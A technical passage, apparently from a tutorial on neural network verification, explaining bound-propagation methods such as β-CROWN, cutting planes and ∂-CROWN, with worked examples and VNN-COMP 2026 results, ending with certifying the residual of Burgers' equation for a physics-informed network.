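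A split also adds a constraint, which plain CROWN cannot fully use. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with CROWN's slopes, the first neuron is exactly x in the case x ≥ 0. The lower line of the second is 0, so f(x) ≥ x. Concretisation then minimises x over the whole box [−1, 2] and returns −1, which it reaches at x = −1, outside the case x ≥ 0. Earlier verifiers passed such constraints to an LP solver, which handles them correctly but is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU).

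*Beta-CROWN* uses Lagrange multipliers instead. If x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, then βx is not negative, so subtracting it from a lower bound keeps the bound valid:

f(x) ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

This holds throughout the case, so the verifier can safely minimise the right-hand side over the entire box. With β = 1 the minimum is 0, which is exact. In a larger network, the backward pass subtracts β from a split neuron's coefficient if the case requires a non-negative input and adds β if it requires a negative one. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers, one per split, by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

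The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect an impossible case. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0 and another requires x ≤ −0.5. If both constraints have the same multiplier β, their x terms cancel, which leaves 0.5β added to the lower bound. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can discard the case.

With both sets of parameters, β-CROWN solves a problem equivalent to the LP with split constraints. It can give tighter bounds than typical LP verifiers because it improves the pre-activation bounds, which those verifiers keep fixed. In the 2021 experiments on image classifiers, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver. It can also stop early, since the lowest bound among all current cases is a valid bound for the whole problem.

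The speed of verification depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits. Common rules choose the split with the largest estimated improvement in the bound. Li, Song and Li (2026) give an example in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* where the width of a neuron's input range is misleading. Neuron A has the input range [−2, 18] and neuron B has [−4, 4], and both have the same weight in the output. Suppose the relaxed network violates the property at a point where A receives 8 and B receives 0. A's chord is then at 9 while its true output is 8, an error of 1. B's chord is at 2 while its true output is 0, an error of 2. B's range is less than half as wide as A's, but B contributes twice the error at the point that blocks the proof.

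Their method finds that point with almost no extra computation, because the final linear bound takes its minimum at a corner of the input box and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner. If the real network also violates the property there, the verifier has found a counterexample and can stop. Otherwise it splits the neuron that contributes most to the error at that corner. Li and colleagues built this rule into α,β-CROWN and report fewer subproblems and shorter running times on image benchmarks.

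### Cutting planes

An added inequality can sometimes do the work of several splits. For the two-neuron function, write z₁ and z₂ for the two ReLU outputs. Then

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

holds everywhere in the box. To check it, note that z₁ + z₂ − x₁ is a convex function of the inputs, so its maximum is at a corner, and at all four corners it equals 1. The two chords together gave only x₁ + 2. With the new inequality the upper bound falls from 3 to 2, the exact value, without any splitting.

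An inequality like this is a cutting plane, or cut. It removes combinations of neuron values that the separate relaxations allow but the network can never produce. A linear programming solver can use cuts directly. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, adds them to bound propagation by giving each cut its own non-negative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for a split. It accepts any linear inequality in the neurons' inputs, outputs and on/off states.

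The hard part is finding useful cuts. General-purpose solvers for integer programming produce them routinely, and GCP-CROWN can borrow theirs, but those solvers struggle with large networks. BICCOS, from 2024, derives cuts from branch and bound itself. Suppose the verifier has proved that no violation can occur when neurons 3 and 12 are on and neuron 7 is off. Let s be 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Any violation that still exists must then satisfy

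s₃ + (1 − s₇) + s₁₂ ≤ 2.

This inequality applies in every other branch, including those that have not split these neurons, where the relaxation lets each s take any value between 0 and 1. BICCOS also shortens the inequality where possible. If the proof still works without neuron 12, the cut becomes s₃ + (1 − s₇) ≤ 1, which excludes more combinations of values.

A BICCOS cut can exclude real inputs, but only ones for which the verifier has already proved the property. Both kinds of cut add parameters to every pass and take time to find, so they may make an easy problem slower to verify.

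### Where to split a curve

For ReLU, zero is the only sensible place to split. Tanh and sine stay curved on both sides of any split, and a product has two inputs that the verifier could split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB to handle such operations. It chooses the split point p in a range [l, u] that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines,

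∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dy + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dy,

where each side has its own pair of lines.

The choice of split point affects how much the bounds tighten. For tanh on [−1, 2], the area between CROWN's two lines is about 1.11. Splitting at 0, where the curve changes from convex to concave, reduces the total to 0.64, but splitting at the midpoint, 0.5, reduces it to 0.35, and the best split, near 0.87, reduces it to 0.25. Splitting at 0 is less effective because it leaves the whole bend between 0 and 2 in one piece, where most of the error arises.

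Searching for p at every split would be slow, so GenBaB computes the best points in advance for a fine grid of values of l and u, and looks up the nearest entry during verification. For a product, it uses the volume between the two planes instead of the area. If one neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, as often happens in large computation graphs, GenBaB adds up their errors. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the gain from each possible split using linear bounds it has already computed, which avoids a full backward pass for every candidate.

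The gains were largest for strongly curved functions. For a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, Shi and colleagues raised the share of problems they could verify from 4% to 60%.

### Splitting the input box

The verifier can also split the input region. Cutting [−1, 2] at zero gives the boxes [−1, 0] and [0, 2]. Within each box, neither ReLU neuron's input changes sign, so f(x) is −x on the first box and x on the second. The bounds are then exact, [0, 1] and [0, 2], whatever slopes the verifier started with. Input splitting needs no multipliers, because each half is still a box and concretisation works on it unchanged.

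*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the full loop, in which the verifier keeps a list of boxes, computes bounds on a batch of them, removes those where it has proved the property, and cuts each remaining box in two. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Splitting a two-dimensional domain into 65,536 equal boxes gives 256 intervals per side, but with 16 inputs the same number of boxes only halves each side. Li and colleagues split neurons for this reason.

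For a network with few inputs, splitting the input domain makes more sense than splitting neurons. The Burgers network from Raissi and colleagues has two inputs and 160 hidden tanh neurons. Splitting one neuron directly improves only one of the 160 relaxations, while halving the time interval usually narrows the range of every neuron and so tightens nearly all of them. ∂-CROWN also splits the input domain, always choosing the piece with the worst bound next.

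The choice of side matters when the inputs affect the output unequally. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Another is to multiply each side's length by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and cut the side with the largest product. Suppose a box is 0.2 wide in t and 2 wide in x, and the coefficients are 10 for t and 0.5 for x. The products are 2 and 1, so the second rule selects t, although the box is ten times longer in x. According to the tutorial, the second rule is generally preferable but does not always help.

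A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, reuses linear bounds that were too weak to prove a property on a whole box. Suppose we want to prove f(x) > −0.5 on [−1, 2]. CROWN's lower line, f(x) ≥ x, is too weak to prove this on the whole box, but it does prove it for every x above −0.5. Only [−1, −0.5] remains, and there f(x) = −x, which is at least 0.5. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that this technique cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

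The same loop can compute a minimum instead of proving an inequality, and a PINN certificate needs this version. Evaluating the function at well-chosen points gives an upper bound on the minimum. Any box whose certified lower bound is above the best value found so far cannot contain the minimum, so the verifier drops it. The answer can be off by at most the difference between the best value found and the lowest certified bound among the remaining boxes.

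### Stability proofs for controllers

Control engineering has been a major use of input splitting. A controller sets the inputs of a machine, such as a drone, from its current state. To prove that it brings the machine back to a target state x*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like an energy: it is zero at x*, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. In a neural Lyapunov function, V is itself computed by a network. If one time step takes the state x to g(x), the condition is

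V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to x*.

The controller, the machine's dynamics and both uses of V form one computation graph, so α,β-CROWN can bound the difference between the two sides. The region causes more trouble. The condition usually holds only in a set around the target where V(x) < ρ, and the verifier accepts only boxes. The tutorial's solution is to enclose that set in a box B and prove, for every x in B, that

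V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

A state with V(x) < ρ must satisfy the second alternative. Its successor then lies in B and also has V below ρ, so the same argument applies at each later step and the trajectory never leaves the set. If the verifier shows that V ≥ ρ throughout a small box, it can drop that box without examining the dynamics.

At x*, both sides of the condition are zero, so a bound with any slack cannot prove it there. In practice, the verifier allows a small tolerance or leaves out a small neighbourhood of x*. If it leaves out a neighbourhood, the proof shows that the state reaches that neighbourhood, but not that it converges to x*.

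When time is continuous, V must decrease in the direction the state moves, so the condition involves the gradient of V. The verifier must then bound a network's derivatives as well as its output. The tutorial extends the graph with nodes that compute the gradient using the chain rule.

Controllers with larger networks may need both kinds of splitting. *Closing the Loop* puts all time steps into one graph, then splits the controller's neurons and the ranges of the machine's state in the same search. Bounding each step separately would lose the dependence between steps, just as interval bounds lose the dependence between neurons.

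### How the verifiers rank

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. It scored 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The first three finished in the same order on the six benchmarks of the extended track. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

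The verifier Vibecheck, new in 2026, combines α-CROWN-style slope optimisation with branch and bound on a GPU, among other techniques. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with another entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither succeeds. In the main track it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner.

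Five of the benchmarks come from control or power systems. The table gives the number of problems each tool solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples. A dash means the results do not list the tool for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
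| Lyapunov stability of a drone | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – |
| Power-flow predictions | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 17 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – |

The safety-certificate problems resemble PINN certification in that the property must hold over the entire range of states, which have two to six dimensions. All six of SuperSimple's answers on these problems were counterexamples, so it proved none of the properties without branching.

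On the drone benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties; the other tools that scored found only counterexamples. The benchmark may have favoured α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed it, but Vibecheck also solved all 80 problems.

The power-flow benchmark is harder in a different way. A network predicts how to run an electricity grid for a given demand, and further operations, including sines, cosines and squares, compute how much the prediction violates the grid's physical constraints. The verifier must show that the violation stays within a tolerance for every demand in an input region with 22 to 402 dimensions.

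Even the best tools still fail on some image classifier problems. On a benchmark of networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems, though the benchmark's designer had deliberately included some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

None of the benchmarks requires a bound on the residual of a differential equation. The power-flow problems are the most similar, since they also involve substituting a network's output into physical equations and bounding the violation, but those equations contain no derivatives of the network.

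## Bounding a network's derivatives

The residual of Burgers' equation contains the network's output u and three of its derivatives, u_t, u_x and u_xx. CROWN can bound the output directly. To bound the derivatives, Eiras and colleagues wrote each one as a computation that uses the network's weights and carried linear bounds through it, which is the core of their method, ∂-CROWN.

### The derivative as a network of its own

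Pick one input, say x, and write ∂ for the derivative with respect to it. The chain rule gives the derivative of each layer from that of the layer before:

∂z⁽ᵏ⁾ = diag[σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾)] W⁽ᵏ⁾ ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾,  ∂u = W⁽ᴸ⁾ ∂z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾.

The recursion starts from ∂z⁽⁰⁾, which is 1 for the chosen input and 0 for the others. Each layer multiplies the previous derivative by the weights, then by the diagonal matrix diag[σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾)], which scales each entry by the slope of that neuron's activation.

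Both σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾) and ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ vary with x, so differentiating again gives two terms. With p⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾,

∂²z⁽ᵏ⁾ = diag[σ″(y⁽ᵏ⁾) p⁽ᵏ⁾] W⁽ᵏ⁾ ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + diag[σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾)] W⁽ᵏ⁾ ∂²z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾,

starting from ∂²z⁽⁰⁾ = 0. This is easier to read for a single neuron. If the value y entering it has first derivative p and second derivative q, the neuron's output has first derivative σ′(y)p and second derivative

σ″(y)p² + σ′(y)q.

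The term with σ″ is the bending that this neuron's activation adds, and the term with σ′ passes on the bending from earlier layers.

The derivative is a second network that runs alongside the original. At each layer it takes y from the original network, applies σ′ and σ″ to it, and multiplies the results by quantities from its own previous layer. To bound the derivative, a verifier needs linear bounds on σ′ and σ″ and a way to bound products of two varying quantities.

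Higher derivatives follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the differentiations into groups. This gives 1, 2, 5 and 15 terms for the first four orders. Eiras and colleagues derived bounds only up to second order. They expect bounds for higher-order equations to be looser, because the residual becomes a deeper network.

Second derivatives also require a smooth activation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks, where it is undefined. PINNs for second-order equations therefore usually use tanh.

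### One neuron, worked through

The function u(x) = tanh(2x) is a network with a single hidden neuron. Its derivatives are

u′(x) = 2 tanh′(2x),  u″(x) = 4 tanh″(2x),

where tanh′ = 1 − tanh² and tanh″ = −2 tanh (1 − tanh²).

For x between 0 and 0.5, the value y = 2x entering the neuron runs from 0 to 1. Over that range tanh′ falls from 1 to 0.42, so u′ lies in [0.84, 2]. The second derivative, tanh″, starts at 0, falls to its minimum of −0.77 at y = 0.66, and rises to −0.64 at y = 1, so u″ lies in [−3.08, 0].

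To bound u″, it is better to treat tanh″ as one function with a known shape than to use its endpoint values or interval arithmetic. Endpoint values give the range of an increasing function like tanh, but tanh″ is not monotonic. Using its endpoint values gives [−2.56, 0] for u″, which misses the minimum and is not a valid bound. Applying interval arithmetic to the formula for tanh″ is sound, but it treats the formula's two factors as independent and gives [−6.09, 0], about twice as wide as the true range.

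The weight 2 appears once in u′ and squared in u″. In general, the second derivative of tanh(wx) is w² tanh″(wx), so any error in enclosing tanh″ is also multiplied by w². In a network with two layers, tanh(w₂ tanh(w₁x)), both terms of the second derivative contain w₁², and one also contains w₂².

For Burgers' equation, a small error in bounding an activation's second derivative can become a much larger error in the bound on the residual. With the viscosity used above, a stationary front between velocities 1 and −1 has the exact form −tanh(157x). Its slope reaches 157 in magnitude, and its second derivative reaches about 19,000. If one neuron produced this front, an error of 0.01 in the bound on tanh″ would become an error of about 250 in the bound on u_xx. After multiplication by the viscosity coefficient, the error in the residual bound would still be about 0.8.

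### Enclosing a product

With one hidden neuron p is just the weight, so the example contains no products of varying quantities. They appear with the next layer. Let v(x) = tanh(u(x)), with u as before. Then

v′ = tanh′(u) u′,  v″ = tanh″(u) (u′)² + tanh′(u) u″.

On [0, 0.5], interval arithmetic bounds each of the two terms of v″ by [−3.08, 0] and their sum by [−6.16, 0]. The true range of v″ is [−4.15, 0]. The interval bound pairs the most negative value of tanh″(u), which occurs near x = 0.4, with the largest value of u′, which occurs at x = 0.

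To keep some of this dependence, ∂-CROWN encloses each product between planes. Suppose a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b lies between b₁ and b₂. Then

ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁,
ab ≥ a₂b + b₂a − a₂b₂,
ab ≤ a₂b + b₁a − a₂b₁,
ab ≤ a₁b + b₂a − a₁b₂.

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative numbers. For example, (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to the first line. Together the four planes form the McCormick envelope, the tightest convex enclosure of a product over a box.

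The product on the left of that inequality is also the plane's error. The higher of the two lower planes has its largest error at the centre of the box, where both planes are too low by (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)/4. The upper planes are too high by the same amount there. The envelope's largest error is therefore a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving both widths reduces it by a factor of four. For v′, the factor tanh′(u) has width 0.41 and u′ has width 1.16, so the error is at most 0.12.

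A backward pass can carry only one upper and one lower plane, just as it can carry only one of ReLU's two lower lines. A single McCormick plane is exact along two edges of the box, but its error at the opposite corner is the full product of the widths. ∂-CROWN uses a weighted average of the two McCormick planes for each bound. Equal weights reduce the largest error to half the product of the widths, the minimum for any single plane. The weights can also be tuned to tighten the final bound, like the slopes in α-CROWN.

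Constructing the planes requires numerical ranges for both factors, so the verifier must work through the derivative network in order, as it does with the original network. It first bounds every y, then every σ′(y), then the first derivatives layer by layer, and finally the second derivatives.

∂-CROWN loses some tightness because of how it groups the second derivative. The term σ″(y)p² contains a square, which is never negative. ∂-CROWN multiplies σ″(y) by p, encloses the result, and then multiplies it by the entries of ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ that make up the other factor p, so the bound no longer reflects that the two factors are equal. If p lies between −1 and 2, p² lies between 0 and 4, but the product of two independent numbers between −1 and 2 can be as low as −2. Hsiang and colleagues keep the square in their second-derivative rule.

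### Lines around tanh′ and tanh″

CROWN's lines for tanh rely on its one change of curvature, at zero. The derivatives of tanh change curvature more often.

The graph of tanh′ is a bell with its peak at zero. It is concave between −0.66 and 0.66 and convex on either side. The graph of tanh″ has a hump on the left and an equal dip on the right. Its curvature changes sign at −1.15, 0 and 1.15, which gives four regions from left to right: convex, concave, convex and concave. The ends of a neuron's range can fall into these regions in 6 ways for tanh′ and 10 ways for tanh″, and Eiras and colleagues give a rule for each.

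If both ends of the range are in one region, ∂-CROWN uses a chord and a tangent, as CROWN does for tanh on one side of zero. If the ends are in neighbouring regions, it uses CROWN's rule for a range that straddles zero, in which each line starts at one end of the curve and is tangent to it in the region containing the other end.

In the remaining cases, a whole region lies between the two ends of the neuron's input range. If that range is [−2, 2] for tanh′, both ends are in convex tails and the bell's peak lies between them. One valid upper line starts at the left end and touches the bell just left of its peak, and its mirror image starts at the right end. ∂-CROWN takes a weighted average of the two, which is also a valid upper line. With equal weights, the average is flat at 1.06, slightly above the peak of 1. The lower line starts at the end closer to zero and touches the opposite tail.

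For u(x) = tanh(2x) on [0, 0.5], the range [0, 1] begins in the concave region of tanh′ and ends in a convex one. The upper line passes through the right end of the curve and touches it near y = 0.51. No tangent from the left end touches the curve within the range, so the chord is the lower line. In terms of x,

2 − 2.32x ≤ u′(x) ≤ 2.31 − 2.93x.

Concretisation gives [0.84, 2.31], so the upper end is 0.31 too high. tanh″ is convex over the whole range, so the chord gives the exact upper bound of 0. The lower bound depends on where the tangent touches the curve. A tangent at the midpoint, y = 0.5, gives u″ ≥ −4.04, while a tangent at the minimum gives the exact bound of −3.08.

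Eiras and colleagues tested how much these rules contribute. They ran ∂-CROWN on the Burgers network for 10,000 seconds, once with their fitted lines for tanh′ and tanh″ and once with a simple baseline that used smallest-area lines when the range stayed within one region and constants otherwise. Both runs used CROWN's lines for tanh. The certified upper bound on the squared residual was 13.0 with the fitted lines and 434 with the baseline, which limits the residual's magnitude to about 3.6 and 21, respectively.

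A constant bound can be fairly tight for one neuron, as the flat line at 1.06 shows, but it has no slope that could cancel the slopes of other neurons. The fitted lines reduced the bound by a factor of 33, to 13.0, which was still about 700 times the largest squared residual found by sampling, 0.018. Most of the remaining tightening came from further splitting.

### Reusing stored bounds

When the backward pass for a derivative reaches layer k, it has replaced σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾) with a line in y⁽ᵏ⁾, but it still has to express y⁽ᵏ⁾ in terms of the input. It could substitute back through layers k − 1, k − 2 and so on, but doing this separately for every layer takes about 1 + 2 + … + L steps, which grows as L².

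∂-CROWN avoids these steps. CROWN has already computed linear bounds

A_L⁽ᵏ⁾x + a_L⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ A_U⁽ᵏ⁾x + a_U⁽ᵏ⁾

for every layer of the original network, and ∂-CROWN inserts them directly. The derivative chain itself, from ∂z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ down to ∂z⁽⁰⁾, still goes through ordinary backward substitution. Eiras and colleagues call this a hybrid scheme and give its cost as growing with L instead of L². The second-derivative pass reuses the linear bounds from the first-derivative pass in the same way.

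The hybrid loses cancellation inside the original network, much as forward propagation does, but it keeps cancellation between terms in the input x because the stored bounds are linear in x.

The main alternative is to build the gradient computation as a graph and give it to auto_LiRPA, which substitutes bounds backward through the whole graph to the input. This also works for architectures without a hand-derived recursion. Eiras and colleagues compared it with ∂-CROWN and with interval bounds on the Burgers network. They gave each method 10,000 seconds on a laptop processor and used the same greedy rule to choose splits.

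| Method | Splits completed | Upper bound on squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| auto_LiRPA | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13.0 |

∂-CROWN completed about seven times as many splits as auto_LiRPA, and the smaller boxes tightened its bounds by more than any lost cancellation loosened them. The experiment does not measure how much looser ∂-CROWN is on a single box. A graphics processor can bound many boxes at once, which might change the margin between the two methods. For the initial and boundary conditions, which involve no derivatives here, both methods reduce to CROWN. The bounds from ∂-CROWN were about 18% higher than those from auto_LiRPA for the initial condition and less than 5% higher for the boundary conditions, differences that Eiras and colleagues attribute to implementation.

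Interval bounds did far worse despite 38 times as many splits as ∂-CROWN.

### Intervals for derivatives

Interval arithmetic is still attractive for derivatives because it is simple and fast. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, use it to enclose a network's values, gradient and Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives) on each box. For a product of intervals A and B, the width obeys

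w(AB) ≤ |A| w(B) + |B| w(A),

where |A| is the largest absolute value in A. A network with large derivatives therefore has wide intervals even on fairly small boxes, and the widths build up from layer to layer.

Gründler and colleagues compute integrals of the network and its derivatives, so a loose bound on a small box has little effect on the result. They repeatedly split the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty and prove that the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks geometrically. A loose box matters more for a worst-case bound, because a single one determines the result.

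Earlier related methods include RecurJac, which bounds each entry of the matrix of first derivatives over a region, and a framework by Laurel and colleagues, which bounds first and second derivatives by running automatic differentiation on sets of values.

Intervals work well if they start out narrow. Hsiang and colleagues use them to certify neural operators, for derivatives up to fourth order. In their residual certificates, the operator's input is one fixed function, whereas a certificate for a PINN has to carry a whole box of input coordinates through the network. The operator's value at each grid node is therefore uncertain only because the computer has to approximate the network's integrals. Bounds on the derivatives extend the result to the points between nodes, and linear bounds are unnecessary.

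### Expanding around the centre of a box

A network's derivative is easy to evaluate at a single point, so *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) evaluates it at the centre of each box and bounds how much it can vary within the box. The algorithm covers tanh networks and derivatives of any order.

At each layer it bounds the first derivatives of y over the box and multiplies them by the box's half-widths. This gives a number ρ that limits how far y can move. A Taylor expansion of tanh′ around the central value of y, with a guaranteed bound on the remainder, then limits how far tanh′(y) can move. For a product ab with central values a₀ and b₀, where a can move by E and b by F, the product can move by at most

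(|a₀| + E)(|b₀| + F) − |a₀b₀|.

Finally, the algorithm multiplies these limits by the absolute values of the next layer's weights and repeats the procedure.

For tanh(2x), the result depends strongly on the box's width. The box [0, 0.5] has its centre at x = 0.25, where u′ = 1.573, and its ρ is 0.5. With the expansion that Haugen and colleagues implemented, the remainder term for tanh′ is 28, although tanh′ never exceeds 1. On a box ten times narrower, ρ is 0.05 and the remainder is about 0.00001.

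Curvature bounds also start from the value of u′ at the centre of the box, but they use a bound on |u″| that holds everywhere. For tanh(2x), |u″| never exceeds 3.08, so u′ can differ from its central value by at most 3.08 times the half-width of the box. The table compares the resulting bounds on u′.

| Method | Box [0, 0.5] | Box [0.225, 0.275] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.84, 2.00] | [1.499, 1.644] |
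| Intervals, using the exact range of tanh′ | [0.84, 2.00] | [1.499, 1.644] |
| Linear bounds | [0.84, 2.31] | [1.499, 1.646] |
| Centre and global curvature | [0.80, 2.34] | [1.496, 1.650] |
| Centre and local variation (Haugen and colleagues) | [−55.5, 58.6] | [1.499, 1.647] |

Intervals are exact here only because there is one neuron, with no other terms to combine. On the narrow box, all the methods are close. On the wide one, the local expansion is useless unless the verifier also applies known limits such as tanh′ ≤ 1. The local expansion therefore suits fine partitions, whereas linear bounds already give usable information on the large boxes that branch and bound starts with.

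The order of the expansion determines how quickly the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. Haugen and colleagues bound the integral of the squared residual in two ways. If they use only the residual's value at the centre of each cell, the excess in the certified norm shrinks in proportion to the cell width. If they also use its gradient there, the excess shrinks with the square of the width. In two dimensions, reducing the excess tenfold takes about 100 times as many cells with the first method and 10 times as many with the second. But the second method requires bounds on the residual's second derivatives, which for a second-order equation means bounding the network's fourth derivatives.

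Such bounds could also help with computer-assisted proofs. In 2026 Ganeshram and colleagues used PINNs to compute a candidate solution of the Euler equations for fluid flow, one that becomes infinite in finite time. To bound the network's derivatives, they first approximated the network with splines (piecewise polynomials). Haugen and colleagues suggest that bounding the derivatives directly could simplify this step.

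### Curvature constants and Taylor models of the output

Bounds on derivatives can in turn tighten bounds on the output. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare three upper bounds on a function f within a distance ε of a centre c:

f(c) + L₀ε,
f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½L₁ε²,
f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½λε² + ⅙L₂ε³.

The constant L₀ limits how fast f can change, L₁ how fast its gradient can change, and L₂ how fast its Hessian can change. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative.

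For tanh(2x) with c = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, the constants are 2, 3.08 and 16, and the bounds are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.90. The true maximum is 0.76. The most detailed bound sets negative curvature to zero, so it doesn't account for the function bending downwards at c. Keeping the actual curvature would lower the bound to 0.81, but in higher dimensions that requires solving a harder optimisation problem.

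Using more derivatives helps only when ε is small enough. The bound with L₁ is at least as tight as the one with L₀ if

ε ≤ 2(L₀ − ‖∇f(c)‖)/L₁,

and the bound with L₂ is at least as tight as the one with L₁ if

ε ≤ 3(L₁ − λ)/L₂.

Here the thresholds are 0.28 and 0.58, so each extra derivative helps. All three bounds take little computation once the constants are known. Entesari and Fazlyab use the smallest.

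The weakness of this approach is its constants, which must be calculated layer by layer for a deep network, so looseness in one layer carries over to the next. The weight 2 in tanh(2x) enters L₂ as 2³, and the corresponding formula for a deep network contains the cube of the bound on how fast all the earlier layers together can change. A global constant must also cover the steepest part of the function, even when the current box is in a flat region. A PINN with a sharp front would therefore have very large constants throughout its domain, whereas ∂-CROWN computes new bounds for each box, which are tighter where the function is smooth.

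In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues apply Taylor expansions to a known function rather than to the network. They train a network to imitate a system's known equations of motion and then prove that the two never differ by more than a tolerance. On each box, they replace the known function with its linear expansion plus an interval for the remainder, and a verifier compares the network with that linear model.

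A bound on the second derivatives limits the remainder. For tanh(2x) on [0, 0.5], u″ lies in [−3.08, 0], so the function differs from its tangent at x = 0.25 by between −0.096 and 0. If this interval is wider than the tolerance, Mathiesen and colleagues split the box without running the verifier. They cut it along the input that they estimate contributes most to the expansion's error. Their method handled systems with up to seven dimensions. A PINN certificate needs similar enclosures for the known functions in the problem, such as the initial velocity −sin(πx), before a verifier can compare the network with them.

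## Certifying the residual of a differential equation

A PINN can be wrong at the starting time, on the boundary or in the interior of its domain, and Eiras and colleagues bound the error in each place. They count a network u_θ as globally correct, with tolerances δ₀, δ_b and ε, if it meets three conditions:

- **Initial:** |u_θ(0, x) − u₀(x)|² ≤ δ₀ at every position x.
- **Boundary:** |a u_θ + b ∂ₙu_θ − u_b|² ≤ δ_b at every time and every boundary point.
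- **Residual:** |f_θ(t, x)|² ≤ ε at every time and position.

The functions u₀ and u_b are the required initial and boundary values, and ∂ₙ is the derivative perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary condition fixes the value of the solution when a = 1 and b = 0, and also involves this derivative when b ≠ 0.

A network with a small residual can still be far from the true solution if it violates the initial or boundary conditions. For example, the function that is zero everywhere satisfies Burgers' equation and its boundary conditions exactly. But the required initial velocity is −sin(πx), which reaches 1 in magnitude, so the function's maximum initial error is 1.

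The tolerances resemble those of a classical solver. Many classical solvers also monitor a residual, but they compute it from a discretised version of the equation, whereas the PINN conditions apply to the original equation at every point.

The initial and boundary conditions are easier to certify because they fix one of the inputs. For Burgers' equation at t = 0, the verifier must bound u_θ(0, x) + sin(πx), which depends only on x. CROWN bounds the network, and two lines bound the sine from above and below. On [−1, 1], sin(πx) is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, like tanh, so CROWN's rules for tanh also apply to it.

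For Schrödinger's equation on the interval from −5 to 5, periodic boundary conditions require u_θ and its slope to have the same values at both ends at every time t. Checking this means bounding the differences between the two ends. Linear bounds suit this because a trend in t that both ends share cancels in the subtraction.

### Assembling the Burgers residual

The residual of Burgers' equation is

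f_θ = u_t + u u_x − (0.01/π) u_xx.

∂-CROWN gives linear upper and lower bounds on u, u_t, u_x and u_xx over any box. The only nonlinear operation left is the product u u_x, which the verifier bounds above and below with McCormick planes.

Suppose u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on some box, and u_x between −2 and −1. One valid upper plane is u u_x ≤ 0.6u_x − 2u + 1.2, so

f_θ ≤ 1.2 − 2u + u_t + 0.6u_x − (0.01/π) u_xx.

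To bound f_θ from above, the verifier replaces u_t and u_x with their upper linear bounds, and u and u_xx with their lower ones, according to the signs of their coefficients. The resulting bound is linear in t and x. The verifier computes a lower bound on f_θ the same way, and the larger of the two bounds' squares is an upper bound on |f_θ|².

It pays to keep the bounds linear until this last step, because the terms of a residual are supposed to cancel. The function u = x/(1 + t) shows how much this matters. It solves Burgers' equation exactly, with

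u_t = −x/(1 + t)²,  u u_x = x/(1 + t)²,  u_xx = 0.

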